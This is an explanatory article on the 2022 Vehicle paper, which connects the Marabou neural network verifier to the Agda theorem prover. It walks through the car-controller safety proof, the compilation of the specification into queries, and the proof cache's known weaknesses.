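# The 2022 Vehicle paper: linking neural network verifiers to interactive theorem provers

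## What problem did the 2022 paper set out to solve?

Vehicle is a small programming language for stating what a neural network must do, with a compiler that translates these statements into input for other tools. Matthew Daggitt, Wen Kokke, Robert Atkey, Luca Arnaboldi and Ekaterina Komendantskaya, who worked at three Scottish universities, introduced it in *Vehicle*, a paper they posted on the preprint server arXiv in February 2022. That August, the five had a talk on the language at FoMLAS, a workshop on formal methods for autonomous systems that use machine learning, held during the 2022 Federated Logic Conference.

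The paper connects neural network verifiers to interactive theorem provers (ITPs). A neural network verifier tries to prove that a network's outputs satisfy given constraints for every input in a range, or to find a counterexample. In an ITP, a person writes a proof and the machine checks each step. The authors linked the verifier Marabou to the ITP Agda because they wanted proofs about whole systems, such as the car in their example, in which a network makes some of the decisions.

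### What each kind of prover can and cannot do

For these purposes, a trained neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns another list. It computes the output through layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the previous layer's values by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. A very common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs on example data look right, but this does not guarantee correct outputs for other inputs, and people can learn almost nothing from reading the weights.

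Marabou takes a network stored as an ONNX file, a standard format for machine learning models, and a query, which is a list of equalities and inequalities over the network's inputs and outputs. It searches for numbers that satisfy the whole list. To prove a property, the user writes a query that describes a violation of it. For example, if the output must stay below 5 whenever the input is between 0 and 1, the query describes an input in that range with an output of 5 or more. If no solution exists, the property holds for every input in the range, which testing could not establish because there are infinitely many. The search is possible because each ReLU node has only two cases, positive and negative. Once the case is fixed for every node, only linear constraints remain, and mathematicians have known how to solve those for decades. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes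 how the current version organises the search through the cases.

A query of this kind has variables for inputs and outputs and nothing else. It contains no road, no wind and no next moment.

Agda has the opposite strengths. In Agda a statement is a type and a proof is a program of that type, so checking the proof means checking the program's type. A user can define a car's position and velocity, describe how the wind changes them from one moment to the next, and prove something about journeys of any length. But it is hard to fit a large network into Agda. Daggitt and colleagues noted in 2022 that recent work in Coq, another ITP, had dealt with networks of just 10 or 20 nodes. Two years later Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in a second paper called *Vehicle*, reported that the largest network verified purely inside an ITP had a few hundred neurons, while specialised verifiers had reached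 millions. Memory is one obstacle. Another is that people who work in ITPs prove things by breaking a system into meaningful parts, and a neural network has no parts that mean anything on their own.

Some researchers had already proved properties of whole systems that contain neural networks. The 2022 paper describes work that used a tool called Verisig to show that a small autonomous racing car never comes within 30 cm of a wall. Verisig handled networks of about 100 neurons. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification...* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) adds that such tools usually guarantee a system's behaviour only over a limited period. In the Vehicle authors' view, the field lacked a general method for carrying a verifier's result into an ITP.

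### Why Marabou

A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query with either a proof or a real counterexample. Marabou is both, apart from rounding errors. Other verifiers are faster but only sound. They compute a region that contains every possible output but is usually somewhat too big. If this region fits inside the permitted region, the property holds. If it doesn't, the result doesn't show whether the network violates the property or the estimate was too loose.

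The authors gave up the speed because of the kind of property they needed. Region-based verifiers handle questions about whether inputs from one region lead to outputs in another. In the car example, the network's output plus twice one sensor reading minus another must stay within fixed bounds, and that inequality mixes inputs with outputs. Marabou treats both as variables, so the inequality is one more line in the query. (The trade-off has softened since. By 2026 some region-based tools had recovered completeness by splitting a problem into cases.)

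### What people had verified before

By 2022 most verification work concerned robustness, the requirement that a small change in the input should cause only a small change in the output. Interest took off in 2014, when researchers showed that imperceptible changes to an image's pixels could change a network's classification of it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition. A network f is robust around an example x̂ if ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ for every x with ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε and δ are small constants. This definition appeals to people who build verifiers because they can use it without knowing what the network is for.

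The best-known exception is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers explored replacing a lookup table of over 2 GB, which turned sensor measurements into advice, with 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes. It takes five measurements, such as the distance and angle to an intruding aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. In *Reluplex*, the work on which Marabou builds, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks. One property, that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, held on all 42 networks they tested. Another failed, and the counterexample was an input on which the network disagreed with the original table.

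These are real safety properties, but they cover only the network's advice. Proving that a network never outputs "clear" in a head-on encounter does not prove that two aircraft will miss each other. That also requires a model of how aircraft move and a proof that good advice keeps them apart, which is the sort of work people do in an ITP.

### Five obstacles

Daggitt and colleagues list five obstacles to linking neural network verifiers to interactive theorem provers, and most of Vehicle's design follows from them.

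Agda and Marabou represent a neural network differently. In Agda it is a function, so a user can apply it to two sensor readings and add the result to the car's velocity. In a Marabou query it is a relation between input variables x0 and x1 and an output variable y0. This difference causes the most trouble when a property mentions the network twice. For example, the property that the output never falls as the input rises is written as f(a) ≤ f(b) whenever a ≤ b, which a query with a single set of variables could not express in 2022. Vehicle lets people write specifications (precise statements of what the network must do) in terms of functions and leaves the conversion to the compiler.

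An ITP that runs short of memory on tiny networks can't handle one with millions of nodes, so Vehicle never puts the network into the ITP. The Agda code declares the network as a postulate, which Agda accepts without a definition or a proof. This declaration gives the function's name and type but not its weights. The size of network Vehicle can handle then depends on the verifier. The car's controller has over 20,000 nodes, far more than any network the authors knew of in earlier ITP proofs.

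A proof can also become outdated when the network changes. Suppose a team copies a network's weights into Agda, proves the car safe, and retrains the network a month later. The old proof still passes every check, but it describes a network the team no longer uses. Vehicle therefore treats the ONNX file as the only authoritative copy of the network and records its hash, a short fingerprint that changes when the file changes. If the team retrains the network and overwrites the file, the hashes no longer match and the proof fails.

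Verification can be very slow. In the ACAS Xu experiments, Katz and colleagues needed 180,288 seconds, a little over two days, to prove one property of one 300-node network. Verifiers have improved a good deal since 2017, but they can still be far too slow to run every time an ITP checks a file, because Agda users often recheck their files several times a minute. With Vehicle, the user runs the verifier once, and later checks in Agda consult the stored result.

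The last obstacle is that a network trained on data alone is unlikely to satisfy a demanding specification, so the specification should shape the training as well. In practice, people wrote the specification separately for the training software, the verifier and the ITP, and checked by eye that the three versions agreed. This check is unreliable, and Cordeiro and colleagues report that researchers have found training and verification using different objectives even for simple robustness. The remedy is to write the specification once and translate it for every tool. The February paper left the translation for training as future work, though the abstract of the August talk already lists training frameworks among the compiler's targets.

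The specification and the ITP proof should treat the network as a black box wherever possible, although training software and verifiers may examine its internals.

### Two earlier specification languages

Even people with no interest in ITPs have reason to want a better way to write queries, because a robustness property that can be written in one line of mathematics takes a couple of thousand lines in the standard query format for a small image classifier. Two other groups had already worked on this problem, and the 2022 paper compares Vehicle with their work.

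*DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) mainly addressed incompatible formats. Almost every verifier required its own format for networks and properties, so a test problem written for one often couldn't be used with the others. DNNV takes an ONNX file and a property written in DNNP, a language embedded in Python, and translates both for any of 13 verifiers. It also rewrites networks to remove operations that a given verifier doesn't support. Together, these steps raised the share of existing benchmarks that the verifiers could handle from 30% to 74%. DNNV supported far more verifiers than Vehicle, which worked with only one in 2022.

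The 2022 Vehicle paper objects that DNNP has no type system and takes its meaning from Python, which makes it hard to translate a DNNP property into the language of an interactive theorem prover, which relies on types throughout. This objection seems right. A later criticism by Cordeiro and colleagues is weaker. They write that DNNP lacks quantifiers ("for all" and "there exists"), but the worked example in DNNV's own paper is a "for all" statement.

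*SOCRATES* (Pham, Li and Sun, 2020) puts a layer-by-layer description of the network, the property and the choice of analysis method into one structured text file. The specification therefore contains a second copy of the network that has to be kept up to date, which is the maintenance problem from the list above. Pham and colleagues describe a language of general logical formulas that covers fairness and linear inequalities as well as robustness. Daggitt and colleagues understate this when they call the language limited and say that it mainly supports forms of robustness. Socrates can also check statistical claims, for instance that no more than 10% of inputs violate a property, which Vehicle could not do. Socrates does not produce anything that an ITP can use.

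### Why not build the language inside the theorem prover?

Vehicle is unusual in keeping its specification language separate from the ITP. When researchers connect automated solvers to ITPs or similar systems, they mostly build the specification language into the host system, so that everything stays within one trusted logic. The 2022 paper says little about why Vehicle differs, and the fuller defence came later.

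Cordeiro and colleagues, including Daggitt and Komendantskaya, concede that the ideal would be a single language with a type system rich enough to express the training procedure, the network and the properties together. They doubt that anyone will build one soon, because machine learning already has its own tools, mostly in Python, and checking such complex types efficiently is an unsolved problem. For the nearer term, they propose an expressive specification language whose compiler passes the work to existing tools, which is how Vehicle works.

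In 2026, Daggitt and colleagues made a more detailed case against representing networks inside an interactive theorem prover (ITP). PyTorch, a popular training library, has about 3,500 operators, whereas earlier attempts to represent trained networks in ITPs supported three. They know of no ITP that can call on modern training software or help to put a finished network onto custom chips. For networks with large inputs, even generating the verifier's queries inside an ITP might be too slow. Work done in one ITP could not be reused in another, and machine learning engineers are unlikely to take up an ITP just to use a verifier. Vehicle's links to training and verification tools, which come to about 64,000 lines of code, are shared by the four ITPs it now supports, and each ITP needed fewer than 1,000 lines in the compiler. *TorchLean* (2026) instead formalises neural networks inside the ITP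 Lean.

The paper acknowledges two drawbacks. First, anyone who accepts the finished proof must trust the Vehicle compiler, because a statement could mean something slightly different in Vehicle than in Agda, though the paper considers this unlikely because the language is so small. They must also trust the verifier, since Agda accepts its result without rechecking it, and a bug in Marabou could therefore put a false statement into an otherwise correct proof. Second, users cannot reason in the ITP about what happens inside the network. According to the paper, there is no known practical case that requires this, and it conjectures that a network with meaningful internal structure could be split into parts, each with its own specification.

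## How does the paper prove that the car stays on the road?

Daggitt and colleagues prove in Agda that any controller meeting a certain condition, the controller lemma, keeps the car on the road. Marabou then checks that the trained network meets this condition. The full Agda proof is in their online code, not the paper, but its argument needs only a few lines of algebra.

### The 1990 problem

The car example goes back to Boyer, Green and Moore (1990), in *The use of a formal simulator to verify a simple real time control program*. They proved by machine that a simple control program keeps a vehicle within three units of a straight course in a changing crosswind, and that the vehicle returns to the course if the wind holds steady for four sampling intervals. Boyer and Moore (1990), in *A Theorem Prover for a Computational Logic*, list this work among the applications of NQTHM, a prover they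 had been developing on and off since about 1972.

Imandra, a company whose theorem prover has the same name, has published a reconstruction of the problem in which all quantities are whole numbers. The wind speed changes by −1, 0 or 1 from one interval to the next and can build up without limit. The hand-written controller receives only the sign of the vehicle's position at the current and previous intervals, which shows the side of the course the vehicle is on but not its distance from the middle.

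The safety proof uses a list of 13 "good" combinations of position and total sideways speed (the wind's speed plus the vehicle's own). From any good combination, every permitted change in the wind leads to another good one. All 13 lie within three units of the course, so a vehicle that starts in one of them never gets farther than that from the course. The guarantee depends on the details of the controller. When Imandra's staff deliberately put a mistake into it, the prover found that three wind increases in a row were enough to break the guarantee.

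Daggitt and colleagues replaced the whole numbers with rational numbers, gave the car a sensor that measures its position with some error, and put a neural network in the controller's place. They kept the safety theorem and dropped the one about returning to the course. With rational numbers there are infinitely many possible positions, so a list of good combinations no longer works and the proof needs inequalities instead. (In 2026 Daggitt and colleagues credited the theorem with the noisy sensor to the 1990 paper. This looks like a slip, since Imandra's reconstruction has no sensor error.)

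### The model of the car

The road is straight and 6 units wide, so the car's position, measured from the centre line, must stay between −3 and 3. The model covers only sideways motion and treats the car as a point. The model's state consists of four numbers that all start at zero: the wind speed w, the car's position p, its own sideways velocity v, and the latest sensor reading s.

Time advances in steps. At each step the environment supplies a wind shift d and a sensor error e', and the state changes as follows, with a prime marking each new value:

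- w' = w + d. The wind shifts.
- p' = p + v + w'. The car's own velocity and the new wind together move it.
- s' = p' + e'. The sensor measures the new position, with an error.
- v' = v + controller(s', s). The controller changes the velocity, which affects the position from the next step on.

The controller receives the new reading and the previous one, and nothing else. It has no measurement of the wind.

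The theorem assumes that |d| ≤ 1 and |e'| ≤ 0.25 at every step. Its conclusion, the system property, is that |p| ≤ 3 after any finite list of such steps. The Agda statement describes the state at the end of the list, but it covers the whole journey because every moment of a journey is the end of some list. The 2022 paper gives no units, but the Vehicle tutorial chapter *Exporting to Agda* uses metres and metres per second, which makes each step one second long.

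### The controller lemma

The proof requires the following of the controller, where x is the new reading and y the previous one:

If |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25, then |controller(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25.

In other words, the controller's output must lie within 1.25 of y − 2x. With a perfect sensor and a steady wind, changing the velocity by exactly y − 2x would put the car on the centre line at the next step, however hard the wind was blowing. The difference x − y is roughly the distance the car has just moved, which equals its total sideways speed, wind included. Subtracting x − y from the velocity would hold the car still against the wind, and subtracting x as well would bring it back to the centre line. The two corrections add up to −(x − y) − x, or y − 2x.

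The lemma places no requirement on the network for readings beyond 3.25, because the proof shows that such readings never occur.

### The induction

A proof by induction shows that a claim is true at the start and that each step preserves it. The claim |p| ≤ 3 is too weak to work alone, because a car at 2.9 that is moving quickly outwards satisfies it and then leaves the road. The proof needs a claim that also covers where the car is heading. Let

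q = p + v + w.

Here p is the car's position, and q is the position it would reach at the next step if the wind did not shift. The stronger claim is that |p| ≤ 3, |q| < 2, and the latest sensor reading is within 0.25 of p. At the start every number is zero, so the claim holds.

Now suppose the claim holds before some step. The new position is p' = p + v + w + d = q + d. Since |q| < 2 and |d| ≤ 1, it follows that |p'| < 3, so the car is still on the road.

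The previous and current sensor errors are e and e', so s = p + e and s' = p' + e'. Both positions are within 3 of the centre and both errors are at most 0.25, so both readings are within 3.25 of the centre. The controller lemma therefore applies, and |r| < 1.25, where r = controller(s', s) + 2s' − s.

It remains to show that the new q is also below 2 in size. The update rule for the position gives v + w' = p' − p, and therefore:

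q' = p' + v' + w'
 = p' + (v + w') + controller(s', s)
 = 2p' − p + controller(s', s)
 = 2p' − p + r − 2s' + s
 = −2e' + e + r

So |q'| < 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 2. The whole claim still holds after the step, so it holds after any number of steps.

The wind speed and the car's velocity both drop out of the last line, so the theorem needs a limit only on how fast the wind changes, not on how strong it becomes. The same bound appears in another form in the 1990 proof, where the position plus the total sideways speed lies between −2 and 2 in each of the 13 good combinations.

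The 3.25 in the lemma is the 3 units from the centre line to the edge of the road plus the largest sensor error, 0.25. The 1.25 is those 3 units minus 1 for the next wind shift, 0.25 for the old sensor error, and 0.5 for the new sensor error, which counts twice because the formula doubles the new reading.

No constant larger than 1.25 would guarantee safety. For example, a controller could output y − 2x + 1.3, which differs from the formula by 1.3. If the wind stays at zero for two steps while the sensor errors are +0.25 and then −0.25, the car reaches position 0.8 with a velocity of 1.25. A wind shift of +1 then carries it to 3.05, just off the road.

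### Three steps with a simple controller

For example, suppose a controller follows the formula exactly, so that controller(x, y) = y − 2x. The wind shifts by +1 at every step, and the sensor errors are +0.25 and then −0.25.

| Step | Wind speed | Position | Sensor reading | Controller output | New velocity | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
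| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −1.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.75 | – | – | – | – |

At step 1 the sensor reads too high, so the controller corrects by 2.5 instead of the correct 2. At step 2 the sensor reads too low, so between the two readings the car appears to have moved a full unit back towards the centre, though it has moved only half a unit. The controller then pushes the car outwards by 0.75 when it should have left the velocity unchanged, and the next gust takes the car to 1.75.

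The car never goes farther than that with this controller, because the controller satisfies the lemma with r = 0, so q never exceeds 0.75 in size and p never exceeds 1.75. If a network's output differed from the formula by almost 1.25, the car could drift almost to the edge of the road.

### How impressive is a 20,000-node controller?

The controller in the 2022 paper is a network with three densely connected layers and over 20,000 nodes. Daggitt and colleagues built it in TensorFlow, a machine learning library, and report that all its weights are different and none is zero, so zero or repeated weights do not inflate its size. Marabou checked the lemma in about 20 seconds. They describe their proof as an improvement of over three orders of magnitude on earlier Coq work, which used networks of 10 or 20 nodes.

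The arithmetic is right, but the sizes are not directly comparable. The Coq researchers represented their networks inside the prover, whereas the car's controller is only a postulate in Agda. The lemma is the only fact about the network that the induction uses, so the induction would be the same for a network of 20 nodes or 20 million. The paper's advance was to make a verifier's result usable in an Agda proof.

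The network's task is also very easy. The formula y − 2x already meets the lemma with one multiplication and one subtraction. Its value runs from −9.75 to 9.75 over the permitted readings, and the network's output may differ from it by anything under 1.25. Daggitt and colleagues call the size of the network "complete overkill", and in their second paper called *Vehicle* they describe the example as a toy scenario that they chose because it fits in a paper.

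The Vehicle paper suggests a more realistic version in which the car must also pass through waypoints or avoid parts of the road. The safety theorem would stay the same, but the network would need more inputs. The lemma allows such goals because the controller can choose any output in a band 2.5 wide. Whether a network could learn to use that band well without ever leaving it is a harder question than the one the paper tested. Marabou would also have to check the lemma for every value of the extra inputs.

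The simplicity of the car model matters more than the size of the network to anyone applying the result to a real car. Boyer and Moore warned in 1990 that a proof of safe interaction with the world is no better than the formal description of the world it relies on. The car model puts no limit on the car's sideways velocity or on how abruptly the controller can change it. In the tutorial's units, the first correction in the table is an instant change of 2.5 metres per second. If the wind kept rising by 1 metre per second every second, the car would be steering against it at about 60 metres per second after a minute. Daggitt and colleagues made these assumptions for simplicity and point out that a continuous model based on differential equations could replace the step-by-step one.

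### A guarantee with no time limit

The usual automated way to verify a system with a neural controller is reachability analysis. A tool starts with the set of possible initial states, computes a set that contains every state the system could reach one step later, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. If none of the sets includes an unsafe state, the system is safe for those steps. In *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, a talk on Vehicle, Daggitt (2026) names CORA and PolarExpress as examples. The performance of such tools falls quickly as the number of steps or the system's complexity grows.

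The induction covers one general step, so the proof holds for journeys of any length. In 2026 Daggitt and colleagues wrote that reachability tools would not help to prove the car theorem. This may be because the wind speed w can grow without limit and the car's velocity v grows with it in the opposite direction, so no bounded set of values for w and v contains every possible case. Only their sum stays bounded. Restating the problem in terms of v + w might let an automated tool get further, but a person would have to work out that restatement.

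Daggitt and colleagues credit Samuel Teuber and others with obtaining unlimited guarantees for systems with neural controllers without Vehicle, by combining a neural network verifier with KeYmaera X, an ITP for systems that involve continuous motion. However, Teuber's group joined the two proofs on paper, so no program checked that the property proved about the network was the same one that the ITP proof assumed. With Vehicle, both versions of the property come from one specification. The user still has to find the controller lemma and a quantity like q, because neither Vehicle nor Marabou can supply them.

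## How does one specification reach both Marabou and Agda?

The user writes the controller lemma once, in the Vehicle language, and the compiler translates it separately for Marabou and Agda. The Agda translation stays close to the original text, while the Marabou translation is almost unrecognizable because a Marabou query can contain so little.

### The specification

In the syntax of 2022, the car's specification looks like this:

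```
type InputVector = Tensor Rat [2]

network controller : InputVector -> Rat

currentPosition : InputVector -> Rat
currentPosition x = x ! 0

previousPosition : InputVector -> Rat
previousPosition x = x ! 1

safeInput : InputVector -> Prop
safeInput x =
  -3.25 <= currentPosition x <= 3.25 and
  -3.25 <= previousPosition x <= 3.25

safeOutput : InputVector -> Prop
safeOutput x =
  -1.25 < controller x + 2 * currentPosition x
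            - previousPosition x < 1.25

safe : Prop
safe = forall x . safeInput x => safeOutput x
```

The first line makes InputVector a name for lists of two rational numbers, represented as tensors (arrays of numbers) with one dimension of length 2. The length is part of the type, so the compiler rejects a specification that looks up a third entry.

The next declaration gives the network's name and type, but not its weights, layers or file name. The user supplies the ONNX file in the command that starts the verification, so the same declaration also works for a retrained or much bigger network.

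The operator `!` looks up an entry in a list, counting from zero. The two position functions use it to give the entries readable names. `safeInput` is the lemma's condition on the sensor readings, and `safeOutput` is what the controller must do when that condition holds. The last declaration is the lemma: for every input `x`, if `x` satisfies `safeInput`, then `x` satisfies `safeOutput`. Its type, `Prop`, marks a statement that Vehicle cannot evaluate by itself.

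### From the specification to two queries

The compiler first reads the ONNX file and checks that the network's inputs and outputs match the declared type. In 2022 it accepted only networks that take one list of numbers and return another. For this step, the authors had to write their own link between ONNX's C library and Haskell, the compiler's language. They also had to patch Marabou, which until then could read ONNX files only through Python.

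This check covers the shape of the data but not its meaning, so the types would still match if someone listed the two sensor readings in the wrong order.

Next, the compiler replaces every defined name with its definition and splits the input vector into separate numbers, p0 and p1. One statement remains:

For all p0 and p1, if −3.25 ≤ p0 ≤ 3.25 and −3.25 ≤ p1 ≤ 3.25, then −1.25 < controller [p0, p1] + 2p0 − p1 < 1.25.

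The 2022 paper reverses the input bounds in its listings of these intermediate steps, printing them as 3.25 ≤ p0 ≤ −3.25. No number satisfies that condition, so the query would have no solution and any network would pass. The mistake is probably only in the printed listings, because the paper's Agda code, which the compiler generated from the same specification, has the bounds in the right order.

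A user could make the same mistake in a real specification, and Marabou would then report success for a network that steers the car off the road. In this example, the Agda proof would expose the error. The induction establishes that both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25, but applying the faulty lemma would require a proof that each reading is at least 3.25 and at most −3.25, which is impossible.

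Since Marabou can only search for solutions, the compiler negates this "for all" statement, which gives a description of a counterexample:

There are p0 and p1, both between −3.25 and 3.25, such that controller [p0, p1] + 2p0 − p1 is either at most −1.25 or at least 1.25.

The boundary values count as failures because the lemma requires the sum to lie strictly between −1.25 and 1.25. A property that begins with "there exists" needs no negation. The 2022 compiler rejected any property that used both "for all" and "there exists".

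A query is a list of constraints that must all hold, so it cannot express "or". The compiler therefore rearranges the statement into separate alternatives and makes each one a query. For the car there are two, since the sum can be too low or too high. Other specifications can produce many more. The compiler rewrites "if a then b else c" as "a implies b, and not-a implies c", which adds more alternatives. If the branches of an "if" are numbers rather than statements, it first moves the surrounding comparison into each branch.

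The queries still contain a function call, controller [p0, p1], which Marabou doesn't support. The compiler introduces the variables x0 and x1 for the network's inputs and y0 for its output. It adds the equations p0 = x0 and p1 = x1, replaces the call with y0, then uses the equations to eliminate p0 and p1. If a query applies the same network to the same input more than once, the compiler uses one set of variables for all the calls, because duplicates would slow the verifier exponentially.

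In 2022 the elimination worked only when the user's variable was equal to a network input. A specification that applied a network to v + 2 produced the equation x0 = v + 2, and the compiler stopped with an error instead of rearranging it to v = x0 − 2. By 2024, as Daggitt and colleagues describe, the compiler could solve such equations with standard linear algebra.

The last pass checks that every constraint is linear, which means that variables may be added together and multiplied by constants but not by each other. It moves the constants to the right-hand side and writes the result in Marabou's syntax. No earlier pass depends on Marabou. The two finished queries are:

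| | Query 1: the sum is too low | Query 2: the sum is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Current reading | −3.25 ≤ x0 ≤ 3.25 | −3.25 ≤ x0 ≤ 3.25 |
| Previous reading | −3.25 ≤ x1 ≤ 3.25 | −3.25 ≤ x1 ≤ 3.25 |
| Violation | y0 + 2x0 − x1 ≤ −1.25 | y0 + 2x0 − x1 ≥ 1.25 |

Marabou combines each query with the ONNX file, so y0 must be the network's output for x0 and x1. If the lemma were false, some pair of readings within the bounds would give a sum of at most −1.25, which solves query 1, or at least 1.25, which solves query 2. The lemma therefore holds if neither query has a solution.

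The argument also works in reverse, so any solution is a real counterexample. For example, a controller that always outputs 0 fails when the current reading is 1 and the previous one is 0. These readings make the sum 2, so they solve query 2.

Marabou's 20-second check of the paper's network, on a mid-range laptop, covered both queries and found no solution to either.

The queries look different in newer accounts of the example because the network takes scaled readings, where a reading p becomes (p + 4)/8. In the queries Daggitt and colleagues printed in 2025, the limits of ±3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the violation in query 1 becomes 16x0 − 8x1 + y0 ≤ 2.75. Substituting (p0 + 4)/8 for x0 and (p1 + 4)/8 for x1 gives the original inequality. The specification still gives its limits in metres, and users do not normally see the queries.

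### The Agda module

Agda already has functions, quantifiers and a way to say "and", so the compiler translates most of the specification line by line. The number 3.25 becomes the fraction 13/4. The lines that matter most are these, with the macro's arguments left out:

```
postulate controller : InputVector → ℚ

abstract
  safe : ∀ x → SafeInput x → SafeOutput x
  safe = checkVehicleProperty ...
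```

The first line is the postulate that stands for the network (ℚ is Agda's symbol for the rational numbers). Agda can use `controller` in definitions and theorems but cannot compute its output for a particular pair of readings. The 2022 paper suggests that, with some effort, Agda could call the ONNX file to evaluate the network. The current manual still lists the lack of evaluation as a limitation and calls adding it a significant undertaking.

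The type of `safe` is the controller lemma. `SafeInput x` is a type made up of four inequalities, and a proof of it contains a proof of each. `safe` must therefore be a program that takes any input `x` and a proof that `x` is within the bounds, and returns a proof that the controller's output is acceptable.

Nobody can write the Agda proof of `safe` by hand, since it would have to reason about a network whose weights are not in Agda. The compiler puts a macro in its place, a small program that Agda runs while checking the file. The macro calls Vehicle, which looks up the stored result of the Marabou run. If verification succeeded, Agda accepts `safe` as proved. The keyword `abstract` prevents other code from relying on how Agda obtained the proof.

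By default, Agda does not let a file start other programs. The module in Vehicle's tutorial turns on an option that allows this, but the user must also add each program to a list of permitted ones, according to the comments in the Agda standard library's *External.agda*.

The user then imports the module into the main proof and derives the controller lemma from `safe`. The derivation takes little work because |x| ≤ 3.25 means the same as −3.25 ≤ x ≤ 3.25.

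A user can get this far without verifying anything. According to *Exporting a specification to an ITP*, a page of Vehicle's current manual, exporting a specification without naming a stored result produces a module in which every property is a postulate. This is convenient for working on the system proof before the network is ready. But Agda will then accept the finished theorem about the car even if no network has passed the test, so anyone reviewing such a proof should check how `safe` is defined.

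In a June 2026 talk, Daggitt named two main difficulties in exporting specifications to ITPs. One is that an ITP can compute the truth of some statements but not of others. The other is making the proof fail when the network file changes.

### Bool and Prop

In most programming languages, a true-or-false expression has the type Bool, and the program can always compute its value. Agda has Bool too, but it expresses theorems as types, and a user can state a theorem without a procedure for deciding whether it is true. `safe` is such a statement, because it covers infinitely many inputs and mentions a function that Agda cannot run.

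The 2022 language made users choose between Bool and Prop. Anything containing "for all" or "there exists" had the type Prop. The condition of an "if" had to be a Bool, because a program must be able to compute which branch to take. Most other operations worked with both types, so the Agda export needed two translations of each. For instance, "and" between two Bools became an ordinary function on truth values, whereas "and" between two Props became the type of pairs containing a proof of each half.

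Vehicle has since dropped Prop, because many machine learning engineers have never encountered the distinction between it and Bool. Users now write Bool everywhere, and the compiler infers which expressions must become propositions. Daggitt and colleagues explained the method in 2026 with a function `neg` that negates a Boolean. Their example specification applies `neg` once in the condition of an "if" and once to a "for all" statement.

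The compiler first leaves open whether each true-or-false operation works on Bools or propositions. It then runs its ordinary type checker with two extra rules: the condition of an "if" must be a Bool, and a "for all" statement must be a proposition. These rules make one use of `neg` a Bool and the other a proposition. The definition of `neg` fits either, so the compiler leaves it general at first and later replaces it with two functions, `negBool` and `negProp`. If someone puts a "for all" inside the condition of an "if", the two rules conflict and the user gets an error message instead of broken Agda code. The car specification's only property is a "for all" statement, so safeInput and safeOutput both become propositions.

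Users have to trust this translation. In 2025 Daggitt and colleagues reported machine-checked proofs that the translations for training and for the verifier preserve a specification's meaning, but they had no such proof for the ITP export. The 2026 paper gives a short argument that is not machine-checked and assumes the type checker and the later simplification steps are correct. This is weaker evidence, but the Agda text is close enough to the original for a person to compare them by eye.

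### The proof cache

The stored result that the macro consults is Vehicle's proof cache, which saves Agda users from waiting for Marabou at every check.

In 2022 the cache was a single file. According to *Verifying a specification* in the manual for an early release of Vehicle, the file held the text of the specification, the result, any parameter values, and the location and hash of each network and dataset. The current edition describes a folder instead, which also contains the queries, a plan for combining Marabou's answers into a result for the original property, any counterexamples, and a hash of the specification file.

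When the macro runs, Vehicle recomputes the hashes and compares them with the stored ones. The check fails if the network has changed. It also fails if someone moves or renames the file, which is inconvenient but harmless.

The cache has several weaknesses.

The 2022 paper acknowledges that a careless or malicious user could edit the generated Agda statement without Vehicle detecting it. If someone changes 5/4 to 1/4 in SafeOutput, the macro still finds a successful result for a property called `safe`, and Agda accepts a much stronger lemma than the one Marabou checked. Vehicle stored a hash of the generated Agda code, but an Agda macro could not find out which file it was running in, so Vehicle had no file to compare with the hash. The authors hoped for a change in Agda. The gap still appears to be open, because the current manual's list of hashed files does not include the exported module,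 and the tutorial's macro passes Vehicle only the cache location. To check for edits, a team can export the module again and compare it with the one in use.

The current manual describes another problem, caused by Agda's caching. Agda rechecks a module only when its text changes, so the macro does not run again if someone retrains the network during an Agda session, and Agda may go on accepting the old proof. This weakens one of Vehicle's main selling points, that a proof fails when its network changes. Vehicle's developers have linked to a proposed fix, which has to be made in Agda. Until Agda is fixed, a team can add the `vehicle validate` command, which compares the same hashes outside Agda, to its automated tests.

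Both editions of the manual also warn against changing a network while verification is running, because Vehicle loads the file repeatedly and does not detect the change. Marabou might check query 1 on the old network and query 2 on the new one, and two passes would then not show that either network satisfies the whole specification.

Protection against an outdated network also depends on the choice of ITP. Daggitt and colleagues compare the four exports that existed in 2026, which cover Rocq (the new name of Coq), Isabelle/HOL and Imandra as well as Agda:

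| ITP | How the network appears | How the verified property appears | Uses the proof cache? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agda | Postulate | Theorem whose proof is a macro that calls Vehicle | Yes |
| Rocq | Function without a definition | Lemma that Rocq accepts after calling Vehicle | Yes |
| Isabelle/HOL | Unspecified function | Assumption about that function | No |
| Imandra | Function without a definition | Axiom | No |

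The Rocq entry applies when the user supplies a cache. Otherwise the property becomes an axiom, much as it becomes a postulate in Agda.

The Isabelle theorem is that any controller satisfying the lemma keeps the car on the road. Retraining the network doesn't affect the theorem, but Isabelle has no record of whether the current network satisfies the lemma. Imandra accepts the lemma as an axiom and has no link to the ONNX file either. With both, the user has to check manually that the verified network is the one in use, and the hashes were meant to replace this check.

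## What did the paper leave unsolved, and what has been settled since?

### Trust in Vehicle and Marabou

Anyone who accepts a finished proof still has to trust Vehicle and Marabou. Researchers have since tried to prove that Vehicle's translations preserve meaning, and to make Marabou produce evidence that a much simpler program can check.

The work on Vehicle is partly done. The training and verifier translations have machine-checked proofs. In 2025, Daggitt and colleagues also reported a proof that the training objective and the verifier's queries are logically equivalent "in some general sense", so a user trains and tests a network for the same property.

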